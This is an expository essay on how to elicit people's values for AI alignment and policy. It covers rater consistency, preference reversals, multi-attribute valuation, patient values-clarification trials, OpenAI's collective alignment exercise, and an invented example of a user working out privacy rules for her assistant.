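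By contrast, the single expert in *Correction as Annotation* (2026) labelled the grammar of medieval Latin texts. When the same or nearly the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, the expert's new labels matched the earlier ones at least 99% of the time. Grammar has detailed rules, and legal documents reuse set phrases, so the expert rarely had to weigh one consideration against another.

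People's ratings can change systematically as well as randomly. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated how subjective 250 texts were, then rated them again. Their new scores correlated only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old ones, but 0.68 with each other. Random errors would not make their new scores agree more with each other than with their old ones, so the two had probably come to share a standard.

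Rating texts and comparing them often produce similar rankings, although people's preferences between bets can reverse depending on which method is used. In one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores calculated from separate human comparisons. Some texts still received very different scores from the two methods. A developer could use either method to find out which texts are generally better, but the choice of method might change the answer in a close case.

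### Which judgements are stable enough

Ordinary RLHF treats each label as a noisy measurement of a single reward. This is a reasonable approximation when one answer is clearly better, when people judge by detailed rules, or when they say "much better" and repeat that judgement later. In these cases, averaging over many people removes most of the error. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers may not need human ratings.

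A weak preference can be useful if it stays the same when the wording and order change. If people still choose one option 75% of the time, that rate describes what they want fairly well. Developers lose little by leaving out fine-grained scores for greetings, since checking that the greeting is acceptable would be enough.

Ratings are least reliable as a guide to what people value for slight preferences between similar answers, borderline judgements of harm, and moral choices in which several important considerations conflict. More raters would make the average more precise, but if they all saw the same wording, the average would still reflect the effect of that wording. For these judgements, a developer needs to ask people more than once, vary the wording and ask for their reasons before treating a majority as evidence of what they value.

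## Ways to elicit values that people cannot state in advance

By 1995, economists had spent more than 25 years asking people to price things like clean air and wetlands, which nobody buys and few people have ever had to value. In their method, contingent valuation, people imagine a market where they could buy protection for something like a wetland, and state what they would pay.

Slovic describes an experiment that he, Irwin, Lichtenstein and McClelland published in 1993. Participants chose between better air quality and a better computer, and also said what each improvement was worth to them in cash. Forty-one percent chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. The two questions were close in meaning, since participants made the choice by saying which improvement was more valuable to them or which they would pay more for.

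The researchers had predicted both halves of this reversal. People who choose between the two look for reasons, and there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air than for wanting a faster computer. People who name a price can draw on what computers cost in shops, but they have no such guide for air. A government could therefore get opposite results from a vote on the two improvements and a pricing survey, even if the same people took part in both.

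### Architects instead of archaeologists

*Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, attributes the problems of contingent valuation mainly to the unrealistic mental work it demands. To price a wetland, a person has to decide which of its features matter, how much each one matters, and what they are worth in total in money. The paper argues that if people construct a value during the survey, its designers should help them do it well and work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". It proposes multi-attribute utility theory, which breaks one hard judgement into several easier ones.

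Suppose a town can restore a wetland, build a flood bank or do nothing. (The town and its figures are invented.) A typical analysis would go like this:

1. Residents say what matters to them, and the analyst gives each concern a measure and a range. Here the concerns are bird habitat (0 to 100 hectares), homes protected from flooding (0 to 200) and yearly tax per household (£0 to £100).
2. Experts estimate how each option would do on each measure. This keeps questions of fact apart from questions of value.
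3. Each resident imagines everything at its worst level and picks the concern she would most like to move to its best level. She gives that improvement 100 points and the others fewer. One resident gives 100 points to saving £100 in tax, 60 to protecting all 200 homes and 40 to gaining all 100 hectares.
4. The analyst gives each option its share of the points and adds them up.
5. The analyst changes the points to see whether a different option comes out best.

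| Option | Habitat | Homes protected | Tax | Points for habitat and homes | Value after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the wetland | 100 hectares | 50 | £60 | 40 + 15 = 55 | −£5 |
| Build a flood bank | 20 hectares | 200 | £40 | 8 + 60 = 68 | £28 |
| Do nothing | 0 hectares | 0 | £0 | 0 | £0 |

The resident gave 100 points to £100 of tax, so each point is worth £1. The restored wetland is therefore worth £55 a year to her, although she never had to name a price for it. This calculation assumes that every hectare, home and pound counts as much as the last. The flood bank stays her best option unless she gives habitat more than about 81 points, twice her actual figure, so the town can rely on that result even if she is quite unsure how much she values birds.

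The points only make sense for the stated ranges. If the wetland could grow to 200 hectares, she should give that larger gain about 80 points. Someone who gives 40 points to either gain because nature matters "a fair amount" is expressing a general attitude rather than a trade-off. The result also depends on the list from the first step. If nobody mentioned that children play by the water, the price will leave that out, however the points are assigned.

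### A building code

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) extends the comparison with architecture by proposing a "building code", which describes faults that can occur when people construct preferences and gives guidelines for reducing them. One such fault is working on the wrong problem. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote the warning that people may use "options or objectives that would not be most critical to them upon reflection". The student who asked for an apartment because she wanted an unfurnished home made this kind of mistake. Bond and colleagues add that a person who overlooks an objective may also ignore information about how the options differ on it.

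The experiments on bets, jobs and prices suggest what else a code should cover. The table pairs each fault with a remedy that follows from those experiments.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A person leaves out something that matters | The student's real wish for an unfurnished home | Ask what matters before showing any options, and again afterwards |
| The units of the answer favour one attribute | Prices for bets that follow the prize money | Ask for both a choice and a price, and point out any conflict |
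| One attribute settles the choice | Lives outweighing cost in the road safety problem | Ask how much of one attribute the person would give up for the other |
| An irrelevant number or option sways the answer | Digits of a social security number, or an inferior third hotel | Vary the number and the options between people |
| The preference fades after the session | Ratings of the two marketing jobs | Ask again after a delay |

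Pointing out a conflict is the riskiest of these remedies. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed to reconcile their answers changed them, but some may just have wanted the interview to end. An interviewer can reduce the pressure by accepting "I don't know" as an answer.

Payne and colleagues note that the code has to suit the purpose, which may be design or prediction. Suppose a park manager wants to know how many visitors will pay £10 at the gate. She should ask people in conditions like those at the gate, where visitors will decide in a hurry with the price in front of them. A council designing a policy for the next thirty years would rather know what residents want after they have thought about it, so the influence of a hurried setting would be an error in its survey.

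Constructing a preference can be rational. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, argues that people often lack a complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that this is reasonable, though she agrees it's irrational to prefer a treatment described as curing 80% of patients to the same treatment described as failing 20%. Without such a ranking, there may be no right answer for a survey to match. Slovic cites the decision analyst Philippe Delquié's view that a good analysis then needs a transparent, logical process free of arbitrariness. This standard is useful, but two analysts who both meet it could still price the wetland differently if they start from different lists of concerns.

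### Exercises for patients

Medical researchers have tested this kind of help in dozens of trials. A patient decision aid, such as a leaflet or website, explains the options for a test or treatment. Many aids include a values clarification exercise, in which the patient works out what matters to her. She might rate how much she minds each side effect, list pros and cons, or choose between imaginary treatments. Some exercises then calculate which real treatment best fits her answers.

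Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, collected 43 randomised trials of such exercises. The comparison groups had no exercise, or only a description of the options and some encouragement to think about them. Two outcomes appeared in enough trials to pool:

| Outcome | What it measures | Trials pooled | Effect of the exercises (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
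| Values congruence | Whether the patient's choice matches the values she stated | 11 | 4 percentage points fewer mismatches (2 to 6) |
| Decisional conflict | How uneasy the patient feels about the decision, from a questionnaire | 14 | 0.20 standard deviations lower (0.11 to 0.29) |

For about every 25 patients who do an exercise, one more chooses in line with her stated values. The average patient who did an exercise also had less decisional conflict than about 58% of the comparison group, if the scores follow a bell curve. These benefits are small, but they are enough to justify an exercise that takes a few minutes.

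The measure of congruence is partly circular. Exercises that calculated the best-fitting treatment scored higher on it than other exercises. But a patient who has just rated her concerns, and then sees which operation best fits those ratings, can score well by taking the advice. If the ratings were a passing reaction to the questions, her choice would match them just as closely. Witteman and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest that the advantage may reflect the similarity between the exercise and the outcome measure.

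A patient can also feel clearer about a decision without making a choice that better matches their values. In experiments by Witteman and others (2020), adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Rating their concerns or listing pros and cons lowered their decisional conflict but brought their choices no closer to their stated values. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found the opposite with an exercise that adapted its questions to each patient's earlier answers. Patients' choices matched their values better, but the patients felt no clearer about those values and no less conflicted.

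Different exercises can also bring out different values. In a 2013 trial by Pignone and others, which Witteman and colleagues include, men considered whether to be tested for prostate cancer. Those who chose between imaginary screening options became slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as their most important consideration. Those who rated and ranked the considerations gave that risk more importance. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to have the test. This looks like a medical version of the casino bets, since the weight the men gave to the risk of dying depended on how the researchers asked.

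The newest review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, August 2026), is less favourable than the 2021 one. It covers 50 studies, published by April 2023, of exercises that measure preferences in numbers. The studies differed too much to pool. The reviewers conclude that three of the seven controlled studies found less decisional conflict, but their own results list one of those three, on knee replacement, as showing no difference. Witteman and colleagues list the same trial as having reduced conflict. Unlike the 2021 reviewers, van Til and colleagues could not conclude that showing patients more about their own preferences leads to better-matched choices.

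Both reviews also show that research conditions differ greatly from those in ordinary clinics. Only 10 of the 50 studies in van Til and colleagues' review used patients who were facing the decision at the time, and only three studies let participants add a concern of their own. Some exercises took three minutes or less, and others half an hour or more. Patients mostly found them helpful, but the detail confused some.

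Witteman and colleagues found no strong results for open discussion. In one of their trials, with 99 people who had advanced cancer, it improved communication about future care but increased distress.

Researchers have to follow up with patients to find out whether they still hold the values an exercise brought out. Witteman and colleagues recommend measuring regret after a long delay. In one of their trials, the exercise reduced regret, but only after a year.

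### Rules from cases

A patient chooses one treatment, but an AI system needs instructions for situations that nobody has described yet. "Respect people's privacy" gives it little guidance. Someone who can't write a better rule may still know what she thinks of a particular disclosure, and case-based methods make use of this:

1. People judge some concrete cases and give their reasons.
2. They draft a rule that produces those judgements.
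3. They apply the rule to new cases.
4. Where the rule and their judgement disagree, they change one or the other, and return to step 3.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which judgements and principles fit together. Judges in common-law countries also develop rules case by case, but they have to deal with whatever disputes people bring to court, whereas somebody chooses the cases in a case-based method for AI.

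That choice strongly influences the rule, because a handful of cases leaves most questions open. Suppose requests for private information differ in five yes-or-no respects, such as whether the information is medical and whether the person asking is a relative. There are then 2⁵ = 32 kinds of request. A rule has to allow or forbid each kind, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. After someone has judged ten different kinds, 2²² rules, or about 4.2 million, still fit her judgments.

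People get from ten cases to one rule by deciding which cases are alike. Hill makes this point against a theory that people choose whatever worked in similar past problems. She argues that similarity isn't given, because a person could have judged the same two problems to be different. A nurse and a lawyer might agree on all ten cases but extend them quite differently to the other 22 kinds. Before people approve a rule, they should therefore see what it implies for cases they haven't judged.

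The developers who revised their criteria while grading outputs in EvalGen partly followed a case-based method. But the researchers supplied the tweets, and each developer worked alone, so the criteria had to satisfy only one person.

When a group writes the rule together, the discussion can change the result. Hill notes that groups such as juries can reach different conclusions from people who deliberate individually. Organisers can record everyone's judgement before and after the discussion to see who changed their mind and ask why.

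### The public ranks a model's answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 members of the public judged cases and OpenAI wrote the rules. The company wanted to compare the participants' views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants lived in 19 countries and had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their native language.

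OpenAI chose the prompts, focusing on situations where people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. Each prompt came with four answers. Three represented different realistic opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, wrote the fourth. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings, scored criteria OpenAI had written, and added their own.

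OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not have to read. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with a model's reading of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model's rankings might have matched people's fairly often even with a different Spec. Ranking the answers again with no Spec, or with some of its rules reversed, would show how much the document contributed.

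OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a model read the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects a researcher could not keep up with many more participants.

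OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company declined to allow political content tailored to particular people and put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had reason to be cautious about tailored political messages. Participants had judged single conversations, in which one such message may look harmless, but a model that writes millions of them could sway an election.

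Participants could add criteria, but they couldn't replace the prompts, weigh one principle against another or comment on the proposed changes. OpenAI admits that it didn't check the final proposals with them and may have misread what they meant. In February 2025, OpenAI had mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the model's behaviour. It could combine the two kinds of review by showing participants each proposed rule alongside an answer the rule would newly allow and one it would newly forbid, then asking whether they still wanted the rule. This would bring the exercise closer to a case-based method.

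### An invented example: when an assistant may share private information

Nora, an invented user, is setting up an AI assistant that will read her messages and calendar and reply to people for her. She has to say what it may tell them, but she has never thought about this, so she writes "use common sense". The setup program then shows her some imaginary exchanges, and she criticises them the way a flat-hunter criticises flats.

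A case that violates a person's values can prompt them to state a rule. Nora's manager asks why she will miss Thursday's meeting, and the assistant tells him that she has an appointment at a fertility clinic. Nora objects at once and writes her first rule: "Never share anything about my health."

**A best-case option.** Next she sees a reply that would suit someone with that wish: "She's away until two and can take calls after that." The manager can plan his meeting without learning about the clinic. Nora likes the reply and realises she'd want the same one if she were away at a job interview. Her rule becomes "Tell people when I'm free, but not why I'm busy. Never share anything about my health."

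**A counterexample** can show people that a rule they stated doesn't match what they want. Nora imagines that she has collapsed in the street and a paramedic asks her assistant which medicines she takes. Her rule forbids the assistant to answer, but she would want it to, so she rewrites the rule: "Tell people only what they need in order to do something I'd want them to do. Don't explain my absences. If you're unsure and there's time, ask me."

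The program also shows Nora a case in which her worried sister asks whether Nora is still taking her antidepressants. Nora can't decide. The program lets her leave the case open, so the assistant will ask her if it comes up. If the program had required a yes or a no, it might have recorded a non-attitude as a rule.

Nora's first rule was probably about health because the first case she saw involved the clinic. If she had first seen the assistant reveal her salary, she might have begun with a rule about money. The program's designers can test for this effect by showing different users different cases first. Nora's final rule mentions neither health nor money, which is a modest sign that it no longer depends on which case she saw first.

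A month later, Nora judges six cases without seeing her rule. Three are old cases with new names and wording, and she gives the same answers as before. This is weak evidence of a settled view, because someone tossing a coin would match all three one time in eight. Her rule predicts her answers to two of the three new cases. It fails on the third, in which her manager asks why she has missed four Thursdays in a row. She now wants the assistant to tell him that she has medical appointments, because he might otherwise think she is avoiding work.

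None of the earlier cases involved repeated absences, so Nora had never had to weigh her privacy against her reputation. This is a simpler explanation than a change of mind about privacy, though she may have changed her mind. She can add an exception for her manager or let the assistant ask her each time. She should also test the exception against a new counterexample, such as a colleague who asks the same question out of curiosity.

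### Cost, invented reasons and missing cases

These methods take time. OpenAI's 1,000 participants produced between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings, most with a written explanation. Reading 20,000 of them at two minutes each would take a researcher about 670 hours. Nora had to judge ten cases to get a rule for one kind of decision, and few people would do that for every kind an assistant might handle.

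The effort of eliciting values is easier to justify when a rule will apply to millions of people, or when a decision is hard to undo, such as whether to have an operation. For smaller matters, designers can have the system ask only when the answer would change what it does. If Nora would be happy with any polite reply to a dinner invitation, the system does not need to ask her about it.

A more serious objection is that the reasons people give for a choice may not be what led them to it. In the choice blindness experiments, people readily explained choices they had never made. OpenAI's participants may likewise have ranked the answers by feel and justified their rankings afterwards, and a rule based on those justifications could then miss what had moved them. Nora might have said that her manager "didn't need to know" about the clinic when her real reason was embarrassment.

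One way to test a stated reason is to check whether it predicts new judgements. If Nora's judgement depends on need, she should accept the disclosure when her manager has to arrange medical leave, but if it depends on embarrassment, she'll still object. The test is imperfect because giving a reason can sway her later answers.

A reason someone thinks of afterwards can also be a good one. Slovic suggests that different justifications may be equally legitimate if people have derived them thoughtfully. Nora may decide that need is a better basis for a rule than embarrassment, even though embarrassment first made her object. The rule then expresses what she wants the assistant to do from now on and doesn't have to explain her first reaction. But she should be able to see the alternatives before she commits, because a fluent explanation of her first rule would be just as easy to produce.

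Some values won't appear in any set of cases. Witteman and colleagues warn that an exercise with a fixed list of concerns may not let patients add their own. More cases help if people can suggest them and the organisers keep adding ones that arise in use. But cases that each show a single conversation can't reveal harms that only appear across many, as with the political messages. To judge those harms, people would need to see what happens when a model applies the same rule a million times.

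Nora's messages also contain a friend's diagnosis. None of her cases involved other people's secrets, and her rule would let the assistant mention the diagnosis to anyone who could help the friend. Nora could add a case about it and decide what she would want. But her decision wouldn't settle what the assistant may share, because nobody has asked the friend, who might want something else.
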